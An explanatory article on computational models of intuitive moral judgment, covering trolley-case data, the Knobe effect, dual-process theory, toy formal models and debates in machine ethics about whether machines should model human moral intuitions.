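# Computational Models of Intuitive Moral Judgment: How They Are Built, Tested and Extended

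## Moral intuitions, computational models and machine ethics

A computational model of moral judgment is an explicit procedure that predicts, from a description of an act, how people will judge it. Researchers use these models to try to predict moral intuitions, which are people's judgments, made without conscious step-by-step reasoning, that an act is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Most existing models deal with short invented stories in which someone must harm one person to save several. The models interest psychologists as precise theories of the mind. They also interest researchers in machine ethics, who study how to enable computers and robots to make ethical decisions.

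Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated moral psychology in the 1970s and 1980s, presented boys and young men with moral dilemmas and studied the reasons they gave for their answers. Around 2001, Jonathan Haidt shifted the field's attention from reasoning to intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes how he told people about a brother and sister who commit incest while taking great care to avoid conception. People condemned the pair and cited the risk of birth defects. When reminded of the precautions, they kept their verdict but admitted that they could not explain it. Haidt concluded that people mostly reason afterwards, to rationalise a judgment they have already made. Most moral psychologists now hold the milder view that many everyday judgments are immediate, but that people can still reason their way to a new one when a case is hard.

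### The trolley cases

Much of the evidence about moral intuitions comes from the trolley cases, which philosophers invented and psychologists adopted. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track next to a heavy man and can push him into the trolley's path. The man will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because the body of the person on the side track stops it.

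Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented versions of these cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. 89% of them judged it permissible to turn the trolley in the switch case, but only 11% judged it permissible to push the man, although both actions sacrifice one life to save five. Most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their pattern of answers, which is a good reason to call the answers intuitions.

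One explanation is based on the role the harm plays in the agent's plan. A harm is a means if the plan works only because the harm occurs, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan would work without it. The principle of double effect, an old rule in moral philosophy, holds that it may be permissible to harm someone for a greater good when the harm is a side effect and not a necessary means. Psychologists turned this rule into the hypothesis that people see harm as worse when it is a means than when the same harm is a side effect. This is a verbal hypothesis, meaning one stated in ordinary language, and it predicts which harm people will judge to be worse but not by how much.

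The switch and footbridge cases cannot test the hypothesis cleanly because they also differ in other ways. For example, the push involves physical contact and creates a new threat, while the switch redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the loop case that differ in only one respect. In one, a heavy man on the loop stops the train. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man is standing in front of the object. Turning the train was judged permissible by 56% of participants in the first version and 72% in the second. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between the switch and the push, so the means/side-effect distinction on its own leaves most of the original contrast unexplained. Another possible explanation is personal force, the direct use of one's own strength against the victim.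 In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and colleagues (2022) cite earlier evidence that personal force and intention interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on whether the other is present.

Later studies confirm the order of the cases but report different levels of approval. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated well-known experiments, retested both of Hauser's pairs of cases, one with about 7,000 people and the other with about 8,000. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2020) collected answers from 70,000 volunteers, but asked what the bystander should do rather than what would be permissible.

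| Case | Hauser and colleagues | Klein and colleagues | Awad and colleagues (country average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Loop, harm as side effect | 72% | 64% | not asked |
| Loop, harm as means | 56% | 53% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 11% | 17% | 51% |

In all 42 countries, support for sacrifice was highest in the switch case, lower in the loop case and lowest in the footbridge case. The average country was evenly split on the footbridge push. The familiar summary that about 90% of people allow the switch and about 90% reject the push describes one other sample. The 42-country sample is unusual too, since Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their volunteers were young, college-educated men.

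### The Knobe effect

To sort harms into means and side effects, a model has to determine what the agent intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people's judgments about intention can depend on whether a side effect is harmful or helpful, contrary to what most theorists had assumed. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Half the participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those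 who read about help said that he helped it intentionally.

The same asymmetry appeared when Knobe moved the story to a battlefield, with a lieutenant who does not care whether his order puts soldiers into the line of fire or takes them out of it. It has also replicated better than many findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues tested almost 8,000 participants and found average intentionality ratings, on a seven-point scale, of 5.34 for the harmful side effect and 2.17 for the helpful one.

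The Knobe effect suggests that the badness of an outcome sometimes affects whether people judge it intentional, reversing the natural picture in which they first judge intention and then use the answer to decide whether the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* sets out several rival accounts, not all of which accept this reading. Knobe's own is that the ordinary concept of intentional action has a moral component. Others see a bias that distorts a purely factual concept. A third group thinks participants call the harm intentional because they do not want to seem to excuse the chairman. A fourth thinks people see the harm as a drawback he knowingly accepted, which a benefit cannot be. The choice affects how a model is built, because Knobe's account and the bias account both require a path from moral evaluation back to intention, and the other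 two do not.

### The dual-process hypothesis

While the means/side-effect distinction concerns features of the act, another very influential hypothesis concerns the mental processes of the person judging it. *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (Greene, 2009) attributes characteristically deontological judgments to automatic emotional responses and characteristically utilitarian judgments to controlled cognitive processes. A utilitarian judgment favours the act with the best overall outcome, while a deontological judgment treats some acts as wrong even when they would produce that outcome. In the trolley cases, the hypothesis is that the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an automatic emotional response that most people follow, whereas the thought of throwing a switch does not, which leaves them free to compare the number of lives at stake.

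Joshua Greene and his colleagues first supported this theory in 2001 with brain scans, which showed more activity in areas then associated with emotion when people considered dilemmas like the footbridge case. They also reported that people who approved of the push took longer to answer, as if overcoming an impulse. Another team reanalysed the reaction times, and Greene conceded that they had overturned his interpretation, though he continued to defend the theory on other grounds.

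Quinlan and Cohen (2025) make a more general criticism in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. Researchers in this tradition infer how people reasoned from the answer they gave, so that whoever accepts the sacrifice must have reasoned in a utilitarian way and whoever refuses it in a deontological way. Quinlan and Cohen point out that this inference works only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind consistently leads to one answer, and neither ever goes wrong. If participants split evenly on a case, half may have reasoned in each way, but the same split would appear if everyone had guessed. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, now holds that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision", and defends it mainly with studies of patients with brain lesions. The hypothesis is in dispute, but it has shaped how many researchers sort their data.

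### What a computational model consists of

A computational model of moral judgment has four parts. The first is a representation of the case, which lists the facts the model can use, such as who dies under each option and whether a death is a means to an end. The second is a function that combines these facts into a result. The function usually contains the third part, free parameters, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and the modeller fits to data. The fourth is an output that can be compared with human answers, either a yes or no, a point on a scale, or the share of people who will call the act permissible.

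A model's output has to match the question that people answered. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2020) describes an experiment in which 65% of participants said that throwing the switch was permissible. In a comparable group, 49% called it wrong, more than the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" meant "not permissible". Blame differs from both judgments because people also blame others for accidents that they could and should have prevented, so a model of permissibility is not necessarily a model of blame.

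A toy example, far too crude to be a serious theory, shows how the parts work together. Represent each trolley case by two facts: M is 1 if the harm is a means and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the agent uses personal force and 0 if not. Let the function be

predicted percentage who permit the act = a − m·M − f·F

where a, m and f are free parameters. Hauser's side-effect loop has neither feature, so a = 72. The means loop then requires m = 16, since 72 − 16 = 56, and the footbridge requires f = 45, since 72 − 16 − 45 = 11.

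Fit is how closely a model's predictions match the human answers. Here the fit is perfect for all three cases, but it is worthless as evidence because the formula, with three adjustable numbers, could have matched any three percentages. The switch case is a real test because it was not used to set the parameters. It uses no one as a means and involves no personal force, so the model predicts 72%, but the observed figure was 89%. A modeller could make the fit perfect for all four of Hauser's cases by adding a fourth parameter, a bonus of 17 points for any track without a loop.

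The repair looks worse on new data. The original formula misses the four percentages that Klein and colleagues obtained by 4.5 points on average, and the repaired one misses them by almost 9. The fourth parameter captured something particular to Hauser's sample along with whatever real effect the loop has. This is overfitting, which means matching the accidents of one data set so closely that predictions for new cases get worse. More parameters make overfitting easier, so researchers compare models using methods that penalise flexibility or hold some cases back from the fitting.

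Many papers report the correlation between predicted and observed judgments, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. A high correlation shows that a model gets the pattern across cases roughly right, but its predicted levels can still be wrong. Both versions of the toy model correlate with Klein's percentages at 0.99, although one version's predictions are about twice as far off as the other's. A high correlation is also easy to obtain with only four cases.

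### Marr's three levels

Even a model that predicts every answer may not work the way a human mind does. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. From top to bottom, they are the problem it solves, the algorithm, or sequence of steps, that solves it, and the physical machinery that carries out the steps. For a cash register, the problem is adding prices, the algorithm is adding digits and carrying, and the machinery may be gears or a chip. Knowing how the chip works would not explain why the register adds instead of multiplying.

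Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, applies the scheme to moral judgment and gives priority to the top level. He thinks a theory of moral cognition will often depend more on the problems the mind has to solve than on the brain mechanisms that solve them. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, similarly distinguishes theories about which information guides a judgment from theories about the process that produces it. He compares the first to the direction of travel and the second to the mode of travel. Evidence for a theory of one kind does not show which theory of the other kind is correct.

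In this scheme, the means/side-effect hypothesis belongs to the top level because it specifies a fact that verdicts depend on. The dual-process hypothesis belongs mainly to the middle level, though the brain scans offered as evidence for it come from the bottom level. Both hypotheses could in principle be true. Mikhail presents Greene's account as a rival to his own, but in a 2007 paper he and Hauser allow that both an analysis of causes and intentions and an emotional response may contribute to the same intuition.

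### Machine ethics and the two meanings of a moral theory

Descriptive claims about how people judge differ from normative claims about what is right. The finding that 89% of a website's visitors judged it permissible to throw the switch is descriptive. Whether throwing it is permissible is a normative question, and many philosophers deny that any survey could answer it. The distinction also affects what counts as a failure in a model. The psychologist Kelly Shaver proposed a model of how people ought to assign responsibility and blame. As Guglielmo notes, this aim differs from describing how people actually assign them, so a mismatch with people's behaviour is not the same kind of objection to Shaver's model as it would be to a descriptive one.

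A theory of how people make moral judgments can differ sharply from a theory of how they should make them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, they preferred it three to one to a gamble with the same expected result. When told instead that 400 would die under the first programme, the preference almost exactly reversed, although the outcomes were identical. A good descriptive model of these people should reproduce the reversal, but an engineer choosing rules for a hospital's software would probably want to leave it out.

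Machine ethicists began with the question of how an agent should decide. According to *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), a handbook chapter, most computational work on morality grew out of philosophical ethics and its interest in this question. Much of that work consists of rules written in formal logic. More recent work also uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. There is less work on how people judge the acts of others, partly because these judgments depend on other complex abilities, including reasoning about causes and about what other people think and want.

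Moral psychologists came to formal models through linguistics. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls suggested that moral judgment might resemble the command of a language as Noam Chomsky described it. Speakers recognise an ungrammatical sentence at once, often without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail pursued the comparison in detail and set out to write down the rules behind trolley judgments. Researchers who wanted machines to take account of human judgment could then draw on psychology's cases, human answers and candidate rules. The trolley data from 42 countries show how far the two fields had merged. Awad and colleagues collected them through the Moral Machine, a website built to explore the ethics of self-driving cars, which offered the three old dilemmas as a "Classic" mode.

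## Why machine ethicists model human moral judgment

Much of machine ethics has involved programming machines to follow a theory of right action from philosophy. Some machine ethicists, however, want their systems to reflect how ordinary people judge, and they give several reasons. These reasons are largely independent, so if one fails, the others can still hold.

### Concepts that philosophers have not settled

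In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) urge machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with data on human moral cognition. They argue that any machine that makes moral judgments needs the concepts of free will, personhood, moral agency (the capacity to act rightly or wrongly) and moral patiency (the capacity to be wronged). Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these concepts, and Bello and Bringsjord expect no agreement soon. But a hospital robot that has to report whether a delirious patient deserves blame for hitting a nurse needs some test of responsibility before philosophers agree on one.

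Bello and Bringsjord also doubt that anyone will build a machine that always does the right thing according to some general ethic and can also explain itself in terms its human partner would understand. They tentatively propose studying folk concepts, the concepts behind ordinary people's intuitions.

According to *A moral companion*, an article on AI and ethics, the legal system exists partly to explain bad actions, which it does in terms of motives and desires. People will probably apply similar terms to robots. In *Holding robots responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) expect people to hold a robot responsible for wrongdoing to the extent that it seems to understand its situation, act intentionally and have free will. A robot with no model of these concepts would struggle to predict how people will judge it.

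However, disagreement among philosophers is a reason to use folk concepts only if the folk concepts are more settled, and some are not. Knobe and Nichols (2011), in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, describe an experiment about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including every decision. Only 14% of participants said that a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in the same universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, and 72% of them said that he was fully morally responsible. A machine that simply adopted the folk concept of responsibility would therefore adopt a contradiction. A model could do better by specifying what leads people to each answer, though it could not show which answer is right.

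### A case study: when does the self cause something?

Bello and Bringsjord tried out their proposal on intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. Experiments by Knobe and Nichols show how odd such intuitions can be. In one, 40 people in a New York park read about John, whose arm twitches because of a nerve disease and knocks a glass off a table, making a loud noise. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more that John caused the noise (4.8 on average) than that he caused his arm to twitch (2.0), even though he caused the noise only through the twitch.

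Knobe and Nichols explain this by a shift in what people count as part of John. When people zoom in on a single movement, they think of the self as an executive that makes choices and stands apart from the body and emotions. When they zoom out to the wider scene, they count John's body and emotions as part of him. The theory predicts that whether John chose to move should matter only when people zoom in. To test this, Knobe and Nichols told 41 philosophy students that a bee lands next to John, who is afraid of bees. His hand either withdraws, which suggests a choice, or trembles. In the zoomed-out versions, the movement also spills a glass of milk. The table gives average agreement with each statement.

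| What John's hand does | "John caused his hand to move" | "John caused the milk to spill" |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Trembles | 3.95 | 5.48 |

The results fit the prediction, although the samples are small. The picture of the self as a separate executive is also contested. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, a reply to Knobe, argues that the deliberating self is not separate from the processes that constitute it.

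To model intuitions about the self, Bello and Bringsjord extended an existing program for mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis (2007) built the program in *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs in Young Children* to explain how children become able to pass a well-known test. In their version, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside. While she is out, the cookie moves to jar B. The question is where Sue thinks the cookie is. In such tests, three-year-olds typically give the object's real location, while four-year-olds typically give the place where the absent person last saw it.

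The program runs on Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture (a general software framework based on a theory of how the parts of the mind work together). When the program detects another agent, it creates an imaginary world in which it is that agent. It copies its own beliefs into this world with slightly less confidence, so that they do not immediately contradict what it infers about the other agent. It then applies a few everyday rules, for example that an agent who can see an object knows where it is, that an object cannot be in two places, and that objects usually stay where they are.

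If the program attends to what Sue could see, the rules lead it to jar A. Bello and colleagues propose that three-year-olds already know all the rules but have not yet learned to attend to the other person's line of sight. On this account, children need only a simple process of learning by association to pass the test, not a new theory of belief.

The 2013 extension added psychological distance, an idea from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. They hold that people can represent an event as near, focusing on its immediate details, or as distant and more abstract. This is similar to zooming in and out. Bello and Bringsjord hypothesised that much of the variation in people's answers might come from how mindreading interacts with the way the mind organises its concepts.

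Bello and Bringsjord describe their results as initial and conclude that studies of folk concepts can enrich theories of cognitive architecture and make data on intuitions easier to interpret systematically. Those are benefits for psychology, and a single case study falls far short of producing a machine that can judge and explain itself. Evidence for the added component is also incomplete, since *Up Close & Personal*, a study of psychological distance in moral judgment, found only partial support for the theory's predictions. The case study mainly shows that a modeller can adapt a program built for one task to a moral concept by adding a component.

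### Reading the minds of the people giving orders

Mindreading also has a more practical use for machines. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. An early version of the robot believes everything it hears. It first refuses to knock down the red tower, but gives in when the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. An improved version trusts its own sensors, but it still knocks down the tower when the operator claims that the owner has given it to him. Briggs then imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has ordered something unethical. Nobody can trick this robot, but it is useless to an honest operator who has mixed up the towers.

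Briggs concludes that the robot has to infer whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the order will do, and wants it done anyway. This is a good argument for giving machines a model of what people believe and intend, but it does not show that they should also evaluate actions as people do. Schellinck and Esfandiari propose designing artificial moral agents from cognitive models. They claim that a machine acting in society without its creator's supervision needs the same capacity as people for dealing with other minds, which is much more than Briggs's robot would need to be safer.

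People's inferences about mental states are hard to separate from their evaluations of conduct. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged it right to kill one person to save others, yet thought badly of the character of someone who wanted to do it. People also judge a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with his own likeness to be a worse person than one who asks for a cash bonus, although they consider neither request wrong. Judgments of character can in turn affect inferences about mental states. People may attribute more recklessness or selfishness to a driver they already think badly of, even when the act and the outcome are the same. A robot that closely copied human mindreading could inherit this tendency and suspect an operator of lying because the operator is unpleasant.

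### The analogy with vision

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, base a broader case on the history of vision research. David Marr treated seeing as an algorithm that turns one kind of information into another, and wanted to describe it precisely enough to program into a machine. In their account, this approach helped engineers build machines that can detect street signs and tell whether a skin cancer is malignant. It also gave psychologists more exact accounts of human vision, for example by modelling parts of it as Bayesian inference, which combines new evidence with prior expectations. Algorithms from the study of human vision helped engineers, and the engineers' difficulties suggested new hypotheses about the mind. Awad, Levine and colleagues hope for the same exchange in ethics once moral theories are also written as procedures with definite inputs and outputs.

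The psychological part of this hope looks realistic. Cushman (2023) reports in *Computational Social Psychology* that social psychologists increasingly rely on formal models of how people draw inferences, explain behaviour, make choices and interact.

The engineering half is more doubtful. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben describes an annual contest in which programs classify pictures from ImageNet, an enormous image database. The winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 25% in 2011. It fell to 15% in 2012 with the introduction of deep learning, in which a many-layered network of artificial neurons adjusts itself to fit examples. By 2015 it was 3.5%, compared with 5 to 6% for humans. Awad, Levine and colleagues point out that such networks develop layers of representation analogous to those in the human visual system. But the networks learned these representations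 through training, without anyone building in a finished theory of human vision. An engineer might conclude that the way to build a moral machine is to train a network on a great many human judgments, without any psychological model.

Vision also has a clearer standard of success than moral judgment. A picture either contains a street sign or does not, so researchers can show that a program classifies pictures better than people do, but they have no comparable way to show that a program makes better moral judgments. The cognitive scientist Mark Ho notes in lecture slides that the functions of perception are fairly clear-cut, while those of morality are less obvious. He still considers computational theory extremely useful for studying morality, and perhaps unavoidable.

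### Cases without a precedent

Awad, Levine and colleagues accept that training on human answers is sometimes enough. One of their examples is kidney exchange, in which a program matches donors with compatible patients. Several matchings may save the same number of patients but give the kidneys to different people, so the program needs another way to choose. Researchers can ask the public to choose between pairs of patients, and a program can learn from the answers how much weight people give to features such as urgency.

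Awad, Levine and colleagues' other example is an outbreak of a new, life-threatening disease that leaves hospitals short of beds, ventilators and staff. There may be no closely similar human judgments for a machine to copy. It would then need the principles and processes people use to make moral judgments, and they see cognitive science as the main way to discover these.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has learned from past decisions about which of two patients should get an available ventilator, and weighs only age and chance of survival. In a new outbreak, doctors must also decide whether to take a ventilator away from one patient to save another. If the two patients have the same ages and chances of survival as a pair in the earlier decisions, the program treats both choices the same way. A model that distinguished between not giving a patient a ventilator and removing the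 one keeping him alive could predict that people would object more to the removal.

That prediction might be wrong. A model of the process does better on new cases only if the modeller has found roughly the right process. The distinction between copying and modelling is also not sharp, because a program trained on a wide enough range of cases may pick up some of the underlying principles by itself.

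The existing judgments in the outbreak example may also be a poor guide. Awad, Levine and colleagues note that clinicians who ration care often follow principles they may not be aware of, and that these can be inconsistent and vary between clinicians. An algorithm could make such principles explicit. Clinicians and ethicists, with input from the public, would still have to decide which are sound and which are biases.

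### Leben's objection

Leben thinks engineers should not make simulating human moral psychology their goal. In his view, moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of getting self-interested organisms to cooperate. Engineers should tackle that problem directly and take from psychology whatever lessons help. He compares the task to building a bridge. An engineer can draw inspiration from the bridge-building traditions of many cultures, but does not need them to work out what will stand up.

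Leben argues that a machine that learned from human judgments would also learn human failings. People favour relatives and familiar people, overlook how their actions affect people far away, and hold false beliefs about what is harmful. Many societies have raised their members to approve of slavery and torture, and Leben points out that even a model citizen of Aristotle's homeland would probably have owned slaves.

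His own solution is the Maximin principle, which he derives from the political philosophy of John Rawls. It selects the action under which the worst-off person fares best. Suppose a rescue robot has two options for saving five people. The first makes four of them certain to survive but leaves the fifth with a 10% chance. The second gives each of the five a 40% chance. Maximin selects the second because the worst-off person has a 40% chance instead of 10%, even though an average of 2 people would survive instead of 4.1.

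Leben's objection is convincing against a machine that only reproduces human answers, but less so against one whose designers model human judgment in order to correct it. Awad, Levine and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They propose a computational version of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise formal principles and measured intuitions until the two agree. An explicit model may also make biases easier to remove, since an engineer can delete favouritism towards relatives if it is a separate term in a formula.

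Leben's alternative also depends on the disputed claims that the function of morality is cooperation and that some solutions to moral problems are objectively better than others. He suggests that readers who doubt the first claim treat his book as being about "cooperation for robots" instead. But a robot that cooperates well does not necessarily act rightly.

### Whether people will accept the machine

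The other main reply to Leben is that people have to understand and accept what the machine does. Awad, Levine and colleagues argue that AI can do little good if the public does not use it, and that people will not use it unless they trust it. They add that a policy with a strong ethical case may still be unworkable if the public rejects it wholesale. If people died because the rescue robot chose the second option, their relatives would want an explanation, and the robot's owners would want to know in advance whether the public would accept that choice.

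This reply allows the robot to decide differently from people. It could follow Maximin and use a separate model of human judgment to predict objections and prepare explanations.

A model that predicts how people judge one another may predict badly how they will judge a robot. For *How Humans Judge Machines*, researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge either a machine's actions or a human's. People tended to react less negatively when workers lost their jobs to technology than when they lost them to offshoring, outsourcing or temporary foreign workers. Explaining a decision is also a separate task from judging one. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, divide the field into moral behaviour, judgments, sanctions, emotions and communication. A model of permissibility covers part of moral judgment, and a robot that has to justify itself also needs moral communication.

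In his Lund University doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues that designers should develop moral machines "bottom-up", paying close attention to the human practices in which the machines will operate, including aspects unrelated to morality. Leben uses the same term for programs that learn from positive and negative feedback, but Stenseke uses it to describe where design should begin, whatever the programming method. Like Awad, Levine and colleagues, Stenseke expects the computational approach to improve our understanding of morality itself. His advice poses a challenge for models built on trolley cases, because the judgments that matter for a robot on a hospital ward are those of patients and nurses about the ward's own routines and conflicts.

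## What a formal model adds to a verbal hypothesis

Awad, Levine and colleagues note that many theories of moral judgment are verbal and predict only the direction of a difference. Such a theory may be insightful and true, but it is not precise enough for a designer who wants to know how patients will judge a particular act by a hospital robot, or for a psychologist who wants to find out whether the theory is wrong.

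A formal model can offer more than a verbal hypothesis because it can have structural integrity, which means that each part is defined and the parts fit together. Its predictions then follow from stated assumptions, and we can trace the effects of changing one part.

### An invented model of the means/side-effect hypothesis

Take the hypothesis that harm seems worse as a means than as a side effect. One could turn it into this formula, whose numbers come from no experiment:

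acceptability = logistic(0.5 × net lives saved − 3 if the harm is a means)

Net lives saved is the number of people saved minus the number killed. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number x into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5, large positive numbers becoming values near 1 and large negative numbers becoming values near 0. The result is the predicted share of people who will find the act acceptable.

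The switch and the footbridge push each save five people and kill one, a net gain of four lives. In the switch case the death is a side effect, so the formula gives logistic(2), or about 0.88. On the footbridge the death is a means, so the formula gives logistic(2 − 3), or about 0.27. As with the earlier toy model, matching these familiar cases is no evidence for the formula.

The formula also has consequences its author may not have intended. Each net life saved adds 0.5 and the penalty for using someone as a means is 3, so six net lives cancel the penalty, and the model predicts that people will split evenly over killing one person as a means of saving seven. Researchers could test this by putting seven people on the track instead of five. The model also predicts an even split when a bystander turns the trolley away from one person and onto another, because no net lives and no penalty give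 logistic(0), which is 0.5. That seems too high, since the bystander would be killing someone for no gain. The verbal hypothesis makes no prediction about this case, so someone working only with words might never have considered it.

### Defined terms and consistent assumptions

For the loop case, the model gives 0.27 if the death on the side track is a means and 0.88 if it is a side effect. The claim that harm as a means is worse does not determine which it is. If a harm is a means whenever the plan would fail without it, the loop is a means case, because turning the trolley onto an empty loop would save nobody. But if the agent must also bring the victim into the situation, as the push does, the loop is a side-effect case.

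A psychologist with a verbal hypothesis can wait for the data before deciding whether a death counts as a means or a side effect. If people disapprove of turning the trolley, the psychologist can call the death a means, and if they approve, a side effect, so the hypothesis survives either way. A modeller has to choose a definition before the formula can produce a number.

Even well-defined assumptions can conflict. In their textbook *Theoretical Modeling*, Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that it is difficult to test whether an informal theory is internally consistent. A psychologist might write that people condemn a harm because they think it intentional and later, with the Knobe effect in mind, that people think a harm intentional because they condemn it. Each sentence sounds reasonable, but anyone who tries to program the theory will find that the program needs the verdict to work out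 the intention and the intention to work out the verdict. One way to break the circle, which also makes the theory more definite, is to let a quick evaluation of the outcome affect the judgment of intention, which then affects the final verdict.

Formalising a theory often means revising it. *Formalizing verbal theories* (van Rooij and Blokpoel, 2020) teaches the process through dialogues between two fictional characters, Verbal and Formal.

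### Predictions that anyone can derive

A verbal theory's predictions can depend on who derives them. *Does Formalising Psychological Theories Advance Scientific Understanding?* (2026) gives the example of regulatory resource theory, which treats self-control as a resource that runs down with use. When several laboratories recently tried to replicate its findings, they had to consult the original authors because the published papers left key details of the experiment unclear. Van Dongen and colleagues, who built a formal version of the theory, concluded that its predictions depend on the unstated assumptions each researcher uses to fill the gaps.

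People also make mistakes when working out the consequences of ideas they understand well. Guest and Martin, in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, call this the pizza problem. Many people are surprised to learn that one 18-inch pizza contains more food than two 12-inch pizzas, although they learned the formula for the area of a circle at school. The large pizza has an area of about 254 square inches, and the two small ones have a combined area of about 226. People who are surprised probably compared the number of pizzas while thinking they were comparing the amount of food. Guest and Martin recommend writing a theory as a program and running it, because modellers can misjudge even their own equations.

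A theory of panic attacks provides a more serious example. In 1986 the psychologist David Clark proposed that bodily arousal, such as a racing heart, can seem threatening, that the sense of threat increases the arousal, and that this vicious circle ends in panic. Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible hands and fine calipers*, turned the theory into equations that update arousal and perceived threat step by step. In a simplified form, the equation for arousal is:

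next arousal = A + α(νT − A)

Here A is current arousal, T is perceived threat, ν is the strength of the threat's effect and α is how fast arousal can change. If A is 0.4, T is 0.8, ν is 1 and α is 0.5, arousal rises to 0.6 at the next step. A second equation then updates the threat from the arousal, and the cycle repeats. The full model also includes a process that lowers high arousal.

Clark's verbal theory does not specify whether each effect follows a straight line or an S-shaped curve, which stays almost flat until the cause reaches a certain level and then rises steeply. Robinaugh and colleagues therefore built all four combinations. Only one produced anything like a panic attack. In that version, threat raises arousal along a straight line, but arousal raises threat along an S-shaped curve, so small fluctuations in arousal usually pass without alarm but occasionally set off a sudden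 surge. When both effects were straight lines, a jolt of arousal instead led to lasting, moderate arousal and threat. All four models fit the verbal theory, so whether the theory explains panic attacks depends on a detail it leaves out, and few readers could have discovered this by imagining the process.

### Tracing failures and reusing parts

When a formal model makes a bad prediction, a researcher can look for the part responsible. Guest and Martin distinguish the theory, its specification in mathematics or another precise form, and the implementation in code. They advise researchers who get an unexpected result to go back and repair whichever of these is at fault. Merely replacing the failed hypothesis with one that fits the data would leave the theory unchanged.

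Suppose the invented model returns 0.92 for the switch case instead of 0.88. The programmer may have counted the five lives saved and forgotten to subtract the one lost, since logistic(2.5) is 0.92. That coding error would have no bearing on the theory. A different fault appears in the means version of the loop, where 56% of Hauser's participants permitted turning the train. If the death is a means, the model's 27% is far too low. The single penalty of 3 is a likely cause. A modeller could split it into separate terms for harm as a means and personal force, as in the toy model, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

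Researchers can also reuse parts of one model in another. Robinaugh and colleagues took a program by Conroy-Beam and colleagues that simulates how people choose romantic partners over many generations. In the original, each person pairs with the available partner who attracts them most. Robinaugh and colleagues replaced this rule with one under which people seek a partner who is as attracted to them as they are to that partner. They changed nothing else, so any difference in the results comes from the rule. In data from 45 countries, the average correlation between partners' general attractiveness was 0.38. The original rule produced 0.45 and the new one 0.64. The new rule also failed to reproduce three other findings about partner choice.

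Robinaugh and colleagues traced at least part of the failure to the way the new rule interacted with the program's assumptions about reproduction. These were auxiliary assumptions, which are needed to derive a prediction but are not part of the theory under test. Formalisation lets others examine all the assumptions, though it does not show which one is false. Guest and Martin call this "open theory" and compare it to sharing data and code. Van Rooij and Blokpoel have published the code for models in their dialogues under licences that let anyone reuse and change it.

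### Meehl's argument about directional predictions

The psychologist Paul Meehl's argument in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) is still central to the case for numerical predictions. He observed that better experiments usually make tests harder to pass for theories in physics but easier for theories in psychology.

A typical psychological theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Researchers test it by looking for a difference in that direction that is too large to attribute to chance. Meehl argued that two groups are almost never exactly equal, because so many influences on human behaviour are connected. He and David Lykken analysed 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs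 of variables.

If some difference almost always exists, a large and precise enough study will detect it. Meehl imagined randomly pairing theories from one urn with experiments from another. Even these worthless theories would predict the right direction about half the time. He compared such a success to a weather theory correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

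A theory in physics more often predicts a particular value, or at least the shape of a curve. As measurements improve, fewer results are compatible with the prediction, so a false theory is less likely to pass the test. Meehl (1990) later called theories strong if they lead to numerical predictions and weak if they predict only a direction or an association.

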